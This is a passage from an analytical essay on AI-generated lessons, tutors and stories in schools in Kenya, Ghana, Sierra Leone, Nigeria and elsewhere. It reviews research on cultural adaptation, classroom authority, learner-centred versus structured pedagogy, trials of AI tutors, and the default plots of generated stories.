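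A bigger problem is that the specialists scored lessons they had prompted themselves. They had supplied local languages and themes, so they were unlikely to find the results foreign. The high marks for teacher agency are also weak evidence about the model, since a teacher can edit any text document.

In their written comments, the specialists preferred the generated plans, which used local materials such as engraved calabashes and woven baskets in the art lesson, though they thought the official plans covered inclusion, sustainability and digital literacy more systematically. But the official plans have to serve the whole of Ghana, and a plan written for one district will nearly always look more local. Nyaaba and colleagues would have learned more about the planner if they had also asked each specialist to adapt the official plan by hand, in the same amount of time, and had other teachers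 compare the adapted and generated plans without knowing which was which.

### Counting cultural references

Expert judgement is slow, so some researchers use a model to count cultural references instead. Mushtaq and colleagues did this in the experiment with cultural instructions described earlier. Their 47 questions gave no country or school grade, and GPT-4o sorted the references in all the models' answers, including its own, into eight cultural categories. If pᵢ is the share of references in category i, and n is the number of categories, the evenness score is

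> S = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n

References spread equally across all eight categories score 100%, and an even split between two categories scores 33%. Without cultural instructions, the models averaged 3.25%, roughly the score for 99 Western references to every one from another category. A system prompt that asked for several cultural perspectives raised the average to 19%.

The low score is evidence that Western references dominated the answers, at least as GPT-4o classified them. But a lesson with only African references would score 0%, as would one with only Western references. The Dagbani lesson would probably score very low, although its examples suit northern Ghana. A Western reference also isn't necessarily a foreign example. A science teacher in Kisumu has good reason to mention Newton when she explains gravity.

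The figure depends heavily on the test. Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2025) used a similar method with 175 questions in *WorldView-Bench* and got 13% without cultural instructions. The score may help check a general encyclopedia or a world history course, where variety is part of the purpose.

### What changing the names achieves

Surface adaptation means changing names, foods, currency or symbols while keeping the lesson's method and values the same. *Bridging the Culture Gap (2025)* follows an English word problem through four steps into Swahili: a direct translation, a version with local names and currency, a partly localised version, and one that is fluent and local throughout. In Suchdev and Lovato's data, models nearly always replaced the names of people and currencies, and usually replaced foods. They kept types of meal and nearly all life events, such as weddings. This does little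 harm, because people in Pakistan also eat breakfast and get married. The models also kept "third-graders", although Indian schools use "Standard 3" and Pakistani schools use "Class 3".

Even changing the currency in a problem can change the mathematics pupils practise. Suppose an American problem asks for the cost of six pencils at $0.75 each. In Kenya, 0.75 shillings would be an absurd price for a pencil. A price of 20 shillings is believable, but it removes the decimals. The teacher would do better to set a problem about metres of cloth, where decimals come up naturally.

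The Kisumu lesson would benefit from some surface adaptation. Changing Brian to Otieno, the bedroom to the yard and the football to a school bag would take about a minute. Fewer pupils would be confused by the setting, and if the Ghanaian results carry over, more of them would get the sum right.

But Otieno's parents still pay him for housework, and he keeps every shilling. The teacher still withholds the answer until every pair has spoken, then praises him for managing without help. A problem about an American girl called Emma who saves for her grandmother's medicine might suit some Kisumu families better. Yet it would fail the Nepal study's relevance rule if the rule were applied to Kenya, while Otieno's lesson would pass.

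## Who talks, who asks and who decides in a generated lesson

To compare how lessons divide authority between teacher and pupils, a reader needs things to look for on the page. Rubel and Goidel (2026), in *ChatGPT's Pedagogical Approach and the Potential for Hidden Curriculum*, ask who decides whether a solution is correct and which tools to use. Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam (2026), in *ConvoLearn*, a collection of tutoring conversations, look at who takes the turns, whether the tutor builds on the pupil's ideas, and whether the tutor acts as the only judge of what is true. Adding the people and books that a lesson trusts gives five questions, which can be put to the two invented Kisumu lessons:

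| Question | Bedroom lesson | Padlock lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Who speaks? | Pupils explain to other pairs; the teacher mostly asks | The teacher explains; the class repeats the steps |
| Who chooses the work? | The teacher sets the problem; pupils choose the method | The teacher sets the problem and the method |
| May pupils question the teacher? | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who corrects mistakes? | Pairs check each other before the teacher confirms | Not specified |
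| Whose knowledge counts? | The pupils' own reasoning | The teacher's on mathematics, the parents' on work |

In the bedroom lesson, pupils may challenge one another, but no step invites them to challenge the teacher, so she keeps more authority than the friendly tone suggests. Elders are also easy to overlook. If pupils asked their grandmothers how they share out a day's takings and tried those methods in class, authority would move to the grandmothers, who are neither teachers nor pupils. Researchers have mostly used single scales from teacher-directed to learner-centred, which have no place for elders.

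### What lesson generators leave to pupils

In *Pedagogical Biases in AI-Powered Educational Tools*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested plain GPT-4 and two commercial products for teachers, MagicSchool and SchoolAI, each with over a million users. They took six Grade 8 topics from American standards, two each in mathematics, science and history, and had each tool write five lesson plans per topic, for a total of 90.

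They first scored the plans for pupil agency, which covers whether pupils set goals, make choices, keep going when work is hard and have a voice in the group. The plans scored poorly. They often had pupils interact, share ideas and solve problems, but rarely let them set a goal, take the initiative or share authority with the teacher. A typical GPT-4 plan had the teacher divide the class into groups and hand each group its data, which left pupils few decisions to make.

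Chen and colleagues then sorted the talk in the plans into five types: rote drilling, recitation (questions that test recall), exposition, discussion, and dialogue, which aims at a shared understanding. They report that rote drilling was the most common, followed by exposition and discussion, and that dialogue was largely absent. The label "rote" is doubtful, because the lessons they describe under it open with a real-world scenario, move on to definitions and worked examples, and close with a summary. That sounds much more like exposition. A safer conclusion is that the teacher did most of the explaining. The article contains no numerical scores, so readers can't tell how poor the plans were or how much the three tools differed.

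The researchers next built their own generator on GPT-4 and put the definition of pupil agency into its instructions. Its plans scored significantly higher in all three subjects with the same teacher's input. The plans had pupils assess their own and each other's work, pick research topics and choose how to present them. A second generator, which added a dialogue phase, produced sample plans in which pupils questioned one another's ideas.

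These gains are partly circular, because Chen and colleagues scored the agency plans on the same framework they had written into the instructions. Like the earlier experiment with cultural instructions, they still show how much a prompt can change a tool's default output. Downes (2025), a Canadian writer on educational technology, objects that the tools arguably produce teacher-centred lessons because people mostly ask for them. That may be a fair defence of the toolmakers, but a teacher who types only a grade and a topic still gets a teacher-centred lesson without having asked for one.

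### Counting the teacher's verbs

Rubel and Goidel provide the numbers that Chen and colleagues leave out. They placed mathematics lesson plans on a scale from direct instruction, a form of teacher-directed teaching, to dialogic instruction, in which pupils work on unfamiliar problems together, compare methods and learn to judge for themselves whether an answer is right.

In December 2024 they asked ChatGPT-4 for a five-lesson Grade 8 unit on probability. One version of the request had no information about the school. The second added a sentence about a "successful school" with high exam scores, whose graduates all go on to four-year colleges, and the third a sentence about a "struggling school" with low scores, where most do not. Three runs of each version gave nine units, or 45 lessons. The researchers then picked out every verb that told the teacher what to do, 368 in all, and sorted them:

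| Teacher's action | No label | "Successful" | "Struggling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show or explain | 69 (58%) | 51 (47%) | 61 (43%) |
| Discuss or draw out ideas | 40 (34%) | 31 (29%) | 39 (28%) |
| Monitor, support or assess | 6 (5%) | 19 (18%) | 25 (18%) |
| Manage the class | 4 (3%) | 6 (6%) | 5 (4%) |
| Encourage and support emotionally | 0 (0%) | 1 (1%) | 11 (8%) |

In every version, verbs for explaining outnumbered verbs for drawing out ideas by roughly 1.6 or 1.7 to one, which puts the plans closer to direct teaching, though not at the extreme. Counting verbs is a crude way to measure who talks, because "define" might take a minute and "facilitate" twenty, but each counts once. The request may also have affected the result, since it mentioned a computer and a projector, which are useful for showing things to a whole class.

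The school labels hardly changed that ratio, but only lessons for "successful" schools included pupil presentations and certain harder topics, such as the addition rule for events that can happen together. Lessons for "struggling" schools had more quizzes and end-of-lesson checks, and nearly all the encouragement. These differences appeared even though every request said the pupils were at grade level.

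This finding comes from only nine units. The statistical test also treats the 368 verbs as independent, although verbs from the same unit are probably similar. Rubel and Goidel point out that "struggling" is a gloomier word than "successful", so the model may have reacted to the tone. If the effect is real, a Kenyan teacher who adds "rural school, low exam results", hoping for a better fit, could receive easier mathematics and more checking. Rubel and Goidel recommend testing the labels used in other countries.

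The invented bedroom lesson therefore gives pupils more say than most of what these tools wrote. Both studies used versions of GPT-4, which is now old, but Tan and colleagues found that much newer models also overuse commands in essay comments.

### How model tutors treat a mistake

The wording of a chat tutor's replies shows how much say the pupil gets. In *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025) compared 2,444 replies to pupils' mistakes in 296 English-language mathematics conversations. An expert human tutor and seven models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude Sonnet, replied to every mistake, and a novice human tutor replied to 76.

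The models' replies were longer than the expert's, more polite and harder to read. They were less likely to press pupils to explain their reasoning or check their accuracy, and less likely to restate what the pupil had said. (One sentence in the paper has the models restating more, but the abstract and the reported differences point the other way.)

Two of the paper's examples, which the researchers picked as extremes, show the contrast. A human tutor asks, "Why are you adding 10mph?" A model replies, "Great job on your progress; let's tackle the next challenge together!" The tutor is blunter but invites the pupil to explain their reasoning, whereas the model's friendlier reply gives the pupil nothing to explain.

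Being polite is therefore different from sharing authority. A tutor can write "Could you please look again at line three?" and still have found the mistake, chosen where to look and decided what happens next. Restating the pupil's idea gives the pupil more authority, because the tutor has to start from that idea and the pupil can object that the tutor has misunderstood it.

Annotators also scored each reply on whether it identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and made the next step clear. On average, the better models scored close to the expert. Among replies to the same mistake, those with more restating tended to score higher (coefficient 0.35) and more polite ones slightly lower (−0.16), while length made no detectable difference. The paper also reports a strong negative result for "agency", but it uses the word for language about action and control, so the result is not evidence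 about whether pupils should have more choice.

Software measured restating more reliably than politeness or pressing for accuracy, so the finding about restating is the firmest of the three. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.83 for restating, 0.74 for politeness and only 0.61 for pressing for accuracy. These scores come from test replies chosen from the extremes, which are the easiest to tell apart. All three findings are based on English conversations, and a pupil in Kathmandu may hear a teacher's praise or bluntness quite differently.

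### Teacher-directed in America, learner-centred in Ghana

American researchers fault generated lesson plans for keeping the teacher in charge, but the Ghanaian specialists in the lesson-planner evaluation by Nyaaba and colleagues praised the plans they reviewed for giving students an active role. One wrote that the generated lesson "employs learner-centered methods, including group discussions and real-life observation tasks".

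Both verdicts can be correct, because Chen and colleagues measured plans against an ideal of agency and dialogue, while the Ghanaian specialists had official plans for comparison. Suppose the teacher talks for 60% of a generated lesson. A researcher who thinks 40% is ideal will call the lesson teacher-directed, but a specialist who compares it with an official plan where the teacher talks for 75% will call it learner-centred.

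The same thing happens inside one country. *Civic Education in the Age of AI* compared 310 generated plans for Massachusetts civics classes, containing 2,230 activities, with two published models of what good lessons contain, and found that the plans rarely called for higher-order thinking or included diverse perspectives. In Kessner and Kaka's *Bots and Beginners* (2025), ten American teacher educators rated social studies plans by AI higher than those by student teachers. In a blind review reported in Kessner and Kaka's *Can ChatGPT Make Quality Social Studies Lesson Plans?*, ten such experts preferred the AI plans for their organisation and lesson design. These results don't conflict, because a plan can fall short of an ideal and still be better than a beginner's. However, the studies rate the quality of the plans more than who has authority in the lesson.

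In Ghana, however, the comparator doesn't explain everything. In the official computing plan, after five minutes of revision, pupils brainstorm what information security means, research its three principles in pairs and discuss them with the teacher's guidance. In the generated plan, the teacher spends 20 of the 45 minutes presenting the principles, with some questions to the class, before groups spend 15 minutes applying them to incidents such as the locked drawer. The official plan is more learner-centred in who does the explaining, at least on paper, because pupils try to find the principles themselves first, though the generated plan gives them more to do with the principles.

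The science plans fit the specialists' verdict better. In the official activities, the teacher leads demonstrations and observations. The generated lesson starts with groups listing recurring events from their own surroundings, such as harvest festivals, and the teacher builds on their lists.

The specialists used the term "learner-centred" in their written comments. Their scoring rubric had no item on who talks or who corrects mistakes, and they may have used the term partly to describe lessons with familiar examples. The specialists and the American researchers also judged different lessons, as well as using different criteria. The specialists had prompted the planner with local detail, whereas the American researchers mostly tested short, standard requests.

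Lesson plans can also be judged against Ghana's official aims. In *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026), an evaluation of a chatbot for teacher education, five experts described the national curriculum itself as learner-centred. An official plan can fall short of that aim, so a generated plan that differs from the official one may be closer to what the ministry says it wants.

In Pakistan, the company Taleemabad supplied 341 public schools with AI-generated lesson plans built on international models such as inquiry in science and "gradual release", in which the teacher demonstrates first and then hands over the work in stages. EdTech Hub found that teachers rated these plans above their own, but that many felt constrained by the script and the fixed pace. A plan that has pupils run an investigation can therefore still reduce the teacher's say in the lesson.

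### Does the country or language change who is in charge?

No published study appears to vary the country or language of a request and then measure who talks, asks and decides in the resulting lesson, though a few come close.

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four older models comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders, then comment on each essay again with one added sentence about the pupil. The models changed how much they commanded pupils depending on how the pupils were described. Pupils labelled as low achievers got more "should", "make sure" and "correct", while those labelled as high achievers got more "consider" and "might". Pupils labelled as English learners got more corrections and fewer comments about argument and evidence, and the words most typical of comments for this group rose from 4.9% to about 8.7% of the words counted. Pupils labelled as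 Black or Asian got more praise and less "should" than those labelled as white.

Every label in that experiment was American. But most Kenyan pupils learn English as an additional language, and a teacher who mentions this to a chatbot might get the more corrective kind of comment.

Naming a country in the prompt may have less effect. *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (2026) compared models' descriptions of teachers' opinions with survey answers. When the prompt named a country, most models' answers about the benefits of AI barely changed. The language of the prompt can matter more, at least for facts. According to *Same question, different history* (2026), a class that asks in Portuguese about a disputed invention may be told about the Brazilian aviator Alberto Santos-Dumont, while a class that asks in English may not. These findings don't show whether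 a lesson requested in Swahili would have a stricter teacher.

An experiment could separate the effect of the country named in a lesson request from the effect of the language it is written in. Researchers would write one plain request in English that names no country. For Kenya, Nepal and Brazil, they would add three versions each: one in English that names the country, one in Swahili, Nepali or Portuguese that doesn't, and one in that language that does. Running the ten versions for six topics on three current models, with 20 repeats of each combination, would produce 3,600 lessons. The repeats are necessary because, as *To what extent is ChatGPT useful for language teacher lesson plan creation?* (2024) found, the same prompt can yield extremely different plans.

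People who know the schools and read the language would then code the lessons, with names, foods and currencies blanked out so that these details couldn't sway them. They would record the minutes of teacher and pupil talk, the choices left to pupils, any step that invites a question or an objection, who first points out a mistake, and every book, elder or other source the lesson relies on. They would code local teachers' plans and official plans the same way, without knowing which were which.

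Chat tutors need a separate test, which could adapt the design of *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026). That paper gave models false statements attributed to a textbook, a teacher, a friend or the internet. Adding a grandparent as a source, and varying the country and language, would show whose errors a tutor corrects openly and whose it leaves uncorrected.

Published scores that rank countries by how readily people accept authority are a risky substitute for local teachers' lesson plans, which researchers would be most tempted to skip. In *The Effects of Cultural dimensions and Demographic Characteristics on E-learning Acceptance* (2016), Lebanese students scored somewhat higher than British students on accepting an instructor's power, but both groups were in the lower half of the scale, although a well-known ranking by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede puts Arab countries high. If naming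 Kenya made a model write longer teacher explanations, that could look like sensitivity to local custom, but it would be a stereotype if Kenyan teachers' own plans had shorter ones.

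## Whether imported teaching methods help pupils learn

The bedroom lesson has children in Kisumu find their own way to divide 400 by 50 before anyone has shown them one. Local teachers might never teach this way, but their pupils might learn more or less from it than from their usual lessons. Researchers were debating whether similar methods help pupils learn long before chatbots, because aid agencies had spent years promoting them in poorer countries.

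### The dispute over exporting learner-centred teaching

From the 1990s, many governments in Africa and Asia wrote learner-centred teaching into their curricula, often with foreign money and advice. In *International aid agencies, learner-centred pedagogy and political democratisation*, Tabulawa (2003) argued that aid agencies described the method as a better way to learn but valued it mainly for political reasons. Their interest became explicit after the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, when Western donors were pressing for elections and free markets. In Tabulawa's account, donors expected pupils who chose, questioned and debated in class to become the citizens such a society needs. Tabulawa, who worked at the University of Botswana, considered this a form of Westernisation.

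The timing is only circumstantial evidence of a motive, and a donor with political motives can still recommend a method that works. But if a method is meant to change how children treat authority, a ministry that adopts it is making a political decision and should tell parents that. Cobb (2023) extends the charge to online teacher training, arguing that the Commonwealth of Learning, an intergovernmental organisation, uses free courses to spread learner-centred teaching, and that this moves control of education towards global centres of power. A chatbot that answers every pupil with a question could spread the same norm without training any teachers.

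Gerard Guthrie, a researcher with long experience of Papua New Guinea, defended formalism, his term for the teacher-directed lessons that reformers wanted to replace. In *The Progressive Education Fallacy in Developing Countries* (2011), he argued that reformers had confused a goal with a method. A country may want adults who can investigate for themselves, but it doesn't follow that seven-year-olds must learn by investigating. Decades of reform in Papua New Guinea had failed to move teachers away from formalism, which suited their training and local ideas about how knowledge is passed on. Guthrie therefore wanted to help teachers improve their formalist teaching.

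A method can survive for decades without teaching children much, which weakens this defence. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti et al., 2025) cites a World Bank estimate that about 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a text suited to their age. Many of them have presumably spent their school days listening to a teacher. But they have also sat in crowded rooms with few books, so the figure doesn't show that formal teaching is at fault.

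Schweisfurth, in *Learner-centred education in developing country contexts*, describes the record of learner-centred reforms as "riddled with stories of failures grand and small". The reasons are mostly practical. Ministries gave teachers a short course, often a lecture, and sent them back to classes of seventy. Examinations still rewarded recall, so a teacher who spent a week on discussion risked lowering her pupils' marks. Some pupils and parents also thought that a teacher who asked for their ideas wasn't doing her job. African classroom cultures already mix traditional, colonial and contemporary influences (Schweisfurth, 2014), so formal, teacher-led instruction isn't simply the local way.

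Schweisfurth proposes keeping a few principles but varying how they are applied. Lessons should hold pupils' attention, build on what they already know and relate to their lives. Teachers and pupils should treat each other with respect and have some real dialogue, and examinations should test what the curriculum asks for. None of this requires group work. A teacher at the front of a crowded room could do most of it by asking three pupils how they got their answers and using one of their mistakes to explain the next step.

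Defenders of change have two further replies. The first is that children have rights whatever the local custom. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which nearly every country has ratified, protects a child's dignity and right to be heard. That is a strong reason to stop a teacher from caning pupils for wrong answers, even if caning raised marks, but a weak reason to make pupils choose their own method of division. The second reply is that pupils learn more with imported methods. Whether they do depends on the method and needs evidence.

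### The evidence for structured pedagogy

Structured pedagogy is the best-supported classroom method in these countries. It gives teachers detailed lesson guides, matching pupil materials, training and coaching. In a typical lesson, which looks rather different from the bedroom lesson, the teacher demonstrates a skill, the class practises it with her, and then pupils try it alone.

The Global Education Evidence Advisory Panel (GEEAP) rates it a "great buy" in *2023 Cost-Effective Approaches to Improve Global Learning*. This is the top category, for highly cost-effective programmes with strong evidence behind them. GEEAP is an independent group of researchers and officials convened by the British government, UNICEF and the World Bank, and its ratings draw on more than 550 evaluations. The panel also gives its top rating to grouping pupils by what they can do instead of by grade.

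A newer review, *Effective Reading Instruction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Alvarez-Marinelli, Boggild-Jones and colleagues, 2025), recommends that teachers demonstrate and explain each skill directly, with clear examples, before pupils practise it alone, and that they teach skills in a logical order. GEEAP published the review, but the judgements are the researchers' own, not the panel's. Because the review covers reading, it is only indirect evidence about division.

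Researchers usually report gains in standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores spread. A gain of 0.25 would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. In *The Impact of Education Programmes on Learning and School Participation in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Snilstveit and colleagues (2016) put the average effect of structured pedagogy at about 0.23 in language and 0.14 in mathematics. For comparison, De Simone and colleagues cite a median effect of 0.10 across trials of all kinds of school programme in low- and middle-income countries.

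This evidence suggests that the padlock lesson, with its worked example, is probably the better choice for pupils who can't yet divide. It looks more local than the bedroom lesson, but its method is closer to what international experts now recommend. However, the evidence is for a package of lesson plans, pupil materials and continuing support for teachers, and a lesson generator supplies only the plan. GEEAP rates textbooks a "bad buy" when a government funds them without fixing anything else, and a good generated plan could easily disappoint too without the rest of the package.

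Structured pedagogy is also at least partly imported. The Center for Global Development's *Are Developing Countries Tackling the Learning Crisis with What Works?* examined education plans from 134 countries and found that mentions of the method had grown. Donors have encouraged this growth. Benjamin Piper, who directs the Gates Foundation's global education programme, sits on GEEAP and co-wrote the reading review. It makes more sense to judge each method by whether pupils learned from it, because rejecting learner-centred teaching on the grounds that donors promoted it would mean rejecting structured pedagogy too.

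### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials in West Africa tested AI tutors with different teaching methods:

| | Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Gemini's Guided Learning | Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4 | Rori |
| Subject | Mathematics | English | Mathematics |
| Planned use | 90 minutes a week in class for eight weeks | Two 90-minute sessions a week after school for six weeks | Two 30-minute study periods a week, February to August |
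| Comparison group | Ordinary mathematics lessons | No after-school programme | Study periods without Rori |
| Chosen by lottery | 48 classes | Individual volunteers | 11 schools |
| Pupils in main estimate | 1,423 | About 650 | 477 |
| Gain (standard deviations) | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The comparison groups matter more than the ranking of the gains. In Sierra Leone, Gemini replaced half of the ordinary mathematics lessons, so pupils in both groups had roughly the same teaching time. The Nigerian pupils had up to 18 extra hours of English, so their gain could come from the tutor, the extra time or both. In Ghana, too, pupils with Rori did mathematics in a period when the comparison pupils had no tutor.

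#### Gemini in Sierra Leone

Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) has the strongest design of the three studies. The researchers published their plan in advance, and an outside company wrote and scored the tests. Teachers in both groups had the same day of training. In each Gemini lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs with Gemini, the class discussed what they had learned, and the teacher summed up.

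Gemini's messages were strongly learner-centred. Another Gemini model classified about 76% of them as asking a question to help pupils take the next step, and only 2% as giving a direct solution. The adaptation came from the teachers, who set the objectives, wrote the opening prompts and learned to mention the grade and the country in them. In focus groups, 14 teachers described moving around the room and helping pairs instead of lecturing.

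The average gain of 0.26 has a wide margin of error, from 0.03 to 0.49. The published estimates imply that a pupil who started one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below it gained only about 0.05. The improvement came from grade 8. Grade 7 pupils with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it, though only 16 of the classes were in grade 7.

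Many teachers blamed poor reading for pupils' difficulties with Gemini, whose replies could be long. The test results don't clearly support this explanation, since pupils with lower reading scores gained about as much as the others. But most pupils read poorly to begin with, so the trial had few strong readers for comparison.

The gain may not have come from Gemini's questions alone, because the classes that used Gemini also had pair work, class discussion and a new lesson structure. A third group that followed the same four steps with paper exercises would have shown how much Gemini added.

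#### The after-school programme in Nigeria

De Simone and colleagues invited first-year senior secondary pupils at nine public schools in Benin City, the capital of Edo State, to join a programme in June and July 2024. About half were interested, and a lottery decided which of them got a place. Pupils shared computers in pairs and began with a prompt from the teacher, who then supervised without teaching directly.

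The World Bank's team wrote guides and prompts that instructed Copilot to act as a tutor and not just give answers. They also instructed it to make pupils recall what they had learned, ask them why something was true and use concrete examples. Some of the prompt structures came from work by Ethan and Lilach Mollick at the University of Pennsylvania. The team added names and customs from southern Nigeria. This was largely surface adaptation of an imported method, but pupils still appear to have learned from it.

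The main reason for caution is that 36% of the pupils who won a place, and 50% of the comparison group, didn't take the final test. If the pupils who stayed were unusually keen, and more so in one group, the comparison could mislead. The effect remained positive when the researchers allowed for this in two ways. But when they left out the largest school, the effect on the whole test, which included questions about AI and digital skills, fell from 0.31 to 0.16. More reassuringly, pupils in the programme scored 0.21 higher on the school's own English examination, which covered the whole year. In a review of *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, San Martin and Sajid (2025) reproduced all the published results from the data, so the arithmetic is sound.

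*From chalkboards to chatbots*, the World Bank's summary for general readers, says that the programme outperformed 80% of the interventions in a database of trials, including structured pedagogy. This overstates the result, because the figure of about 0.3 standard deviations comes from the whole test, which included questions about AI that were easier for pupils who had spent six weeks with a chatbot. The gain in English alone is about the same as the average gain in language from structured pedagogy. The team also projected gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full year, which assumes that pupils would keep improving at the same rate for six times as long.

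#### Rori in Ghana

Rori, the WhatsApp tutor, uses the most teacher-directed method of the three. It explains a point briefly and sets practice questions in steps. A pupil who struggles gets a hint and then a worked solution. Rising Academies, a school network based in Ghana, built Rori around more than 500 short lessons that follow an international list of mathematics standards, so its curriculum framework comes from outside the region.

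Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, gave pupils in grades 3 to 8 the same 35-question test twice. Pupils with Rori improved by 5.1 points and the others by 2.1. Rising Academies ran all the schools and employed one of the researchers. A quarter of the pupils missed the second test, mainly because of irregular attendance.

The result is less certain than it looks. The lottery assigned 11 schools, but the main statistical test treated 477 pupils as if each had been assigned separately. Pupils at the same school share teachers and timetables, so their progress tends to be similar. If differences between schools accounted for a tenth of the variation in progress, the margin of error would be about 2.3 times as wide, and the result would just miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect may well be large, but results from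 11 schools aren't enough on their own to establish that.

#### What the trials can't separate

The trials differed in subject, test, pupils' ages and amount of extra practice, so the higher figure for Rori doesn't show that hints and worked solutions teach better than Gemini's questions. None of the trials gave some pupils a tutor that demonstrates first and others the same tutor instructed to ask questions first. A ministry would need that comparison to choose between these teaching norms.

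A trial in Türkiye that De Simone and colleagues cite comes closer to testing this. It found that a chatbot could harm pupils' later learning when they relied on it for answers, while a version with protective prompts did better. This supports one foreign-looking feature of the bedroom lesson, delaying the answer, although a chatbot that solves the homework is very different from a teacher who works an example on the board. All of these trials used models that are now out of date.

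### Whether delivery matters more

Some people in African education think the real problem is a lack of facilities and trained teachers, rather than the choice of teaching methods. Kume Luvhani, co-founder of the organisation Vaxowave, told a roundtable at the University of the Witwatersrand in August 2026, "The curriculum has never been our bottleneck. Delivery is." *Ethics and Governance in AI Take Centre Stage at the AITHOS Forum* (2026) reports that Luvhani complained that countries write excellent policies and then find they have no laboratories, internet capacity or trained teachers.

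The trials give this view a good deal of support. In Nigeria, the researchers picked schools with computer laboratories, but power cuts and lost connections still interrupted sessions. Google and Fab AI stationed a monitor at each of their 12 schools to charge the devices and deal with technical faults, but nine teachers still raised internet or power problems. A ministry that bought the same tablets without the monitors would probably lose many of the lessons, and GEEAP already lists hardware alone as a "bad buy". Luvhani also said that AI would amplify the system it enters, and in both Sierra Leone and Nigeria, the pupils who were already doing well gained most.

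Yet delivery depends partly on method, because some methods are much harder to deliver. The bedroom lesson needs a teacher who can listen to thirty-five pairs, spot the wrong explanations and correct them before the lesson ends, while the padlock lesson needs only a board and a teacher who can do division. In some of the failed reforms Schweisfurth describes, ministries chose methods that their schools had no means to carry out.

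### Higher scores and acceptable values

Even a perfect trial of a lesson would not settle whether its values are good ones. If researchers tested the padlock lesson in a hundred schools and found a gain of 0.3, the worked example would probably be the cause. Every girl in those schools would also have read that a good daughter helps her mother in the kitchen. A division test would not measure whether she believed it, and her marks might be just as high if she did.

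People can also judge the same figure differently because they want different things from a school, and more data on test scores wouldn't settle that disagreement. Parents who want the brightest children to reach university might be delighted with the Sierra Leone result. Others might think that a school's first duty is to the children who are behind, and prefer a tutor that helped those children even if its average gain was smaller.

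A good cultural fit also doesn't show that pupils are learning. One teacher in Sierra Leone said that Gemini's praise puzzled the children. They were used to "Correct, can we clap for her?", and when Gemini wrote "Exactly!" they asked what it meant. Another teacher saw Gemini teach the laws of indices in Krio, the country's common language. Local forms of praise and lessons in Krio would make the tutor feel more familiar, and Krio might well help pupils who read English poorly, but the trial didn't measure the effect of either.

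A teacher can often change the values in a lesson without changing the teaching method. For instance, letting Achieng run the stall is unlikely to make pupils worse at division.

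## The morals of generated stories and the framing of social questions

Most of the values in a division lesson are in the setting and the closing line, which a teacher can change in a minute, but the values in a story for a reading class are in the events. Suppose a teacher in Kisumu asks a model for a short story about honesty and gets this one. Achieng is minding the family stall when a customer leaves 500 shillings on the counter. She runs after him through the market and returns the money. He rewards her with 50 shillings, and the story ends, "Honesty always pays."

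The plot makes honesty easy, since Achieng has no good reason to keep the money. If the customer had cheated her father the week before, she would have to weigh honesty against loyalty to her family. The reward also gives pupils a reason to be honest, which the closing line emphasises. If Achieng earned her grandmother's praise in front of the neighbours instead of 50 shillings, or earned nothing, each ending would give pupils a different reason.

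Pupils may not agree with the moral a story states. In Aesop's fable, a hardworking ant refuses to share its food with a grasshopper. Wu and Piper (2026) point out in *Lessons Without Borders?* that one reader may conclude that hard work pays off and another that those who have plenty should share.

A model can also keep a moral while changing who acts on it. In *Same Lesson, Different Story*, Alshaalan, Albaker and colleagues (2026) had four small models write stories from proverbs in 15 languages. Replacing a proverb with its translated counterpart changed the overall meaning of the stories only modestly, but it changed which characters appeared and how powerful they seemed. The measure of power is crude, because software checked only whether the word for a character was closer in meaning to terms like "leader" or "victim", and ignored what the character did. Still, a teacher who read only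 the last line of Achieng's story wouldn't notice if a police officer had caught her with the money and made her return it.

### One plot for 236 countries

For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) collected 11,800 stories from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in January 2025. They requested 50 stories for each of 236 countries and territories, changing only the nationality in the request. Norwegian stories had fjords and Palestinian ones had olive trees, but the plots were very similar. In a typical story, the main character lives in or returns to a small town and finds that people have lost touch with their heritage or that a developer threatens the old buildings. The character brings everyone together, often with a festival, and the community recovers.

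In one Ghanaian story, the village elders are tired, and young people "absorbed in smartphones and the lure of the city" have forgotten the old customs. The main character organises a festival, teaches everyone traditional dances and so revives the village. Some of the Indian stories start with a character leaving the village to get an education, but in many of these the character comes back.

The hero of the Ghanaian story succeeds by restoring customs that everyone shares, whereas Brian, in the bedroom lesson, is praised for reaching his own goal without help. "Western individualism" therefore describes this default poorly. A parent in Kisumu who worries that children are forgetting their heritage might be delighted with such stories, but a parent who has sold a cow to send a daughter to university in Nairobi might object if story after story ends happily with a return to the village.

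The plot may still be American in origin. The American stories follow it too, and Rettberg and Wigers compare them with the television films of Hallmark, an American company. A *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark films found that in 40% of them the main character returns to the small town where she grew up. By contrast, Askeladden, the hero of Norway's best-known folktales, leaves an oppressive family, outwits his opponents and wins a princess and half a kingdom, with no thought of going home. A generated story can therefore promote tradition in general without drawing on the traditional stories of the country it is about.

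The plot also keeps conflict mild. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals and hold vigils, and after years of protest around the world, a peace agreement lets them go home. Rettberg and Wigers think this blandness probably comes partly from safety filtering and partly from models reproducing common patterns.

The researchers read the stories for four nationalities closely and sampled many others, but they did not read every story or count how many followed the plot. Asking for a "Ghanaian story" may also prompt themes of heritage that asking for "a story for Grade 4 in Accra" would not. gpt-4o-mini is now an old model, although *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey of research, cites evidence that tidy character arcs dominate generated stories regardless of the model's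 size.

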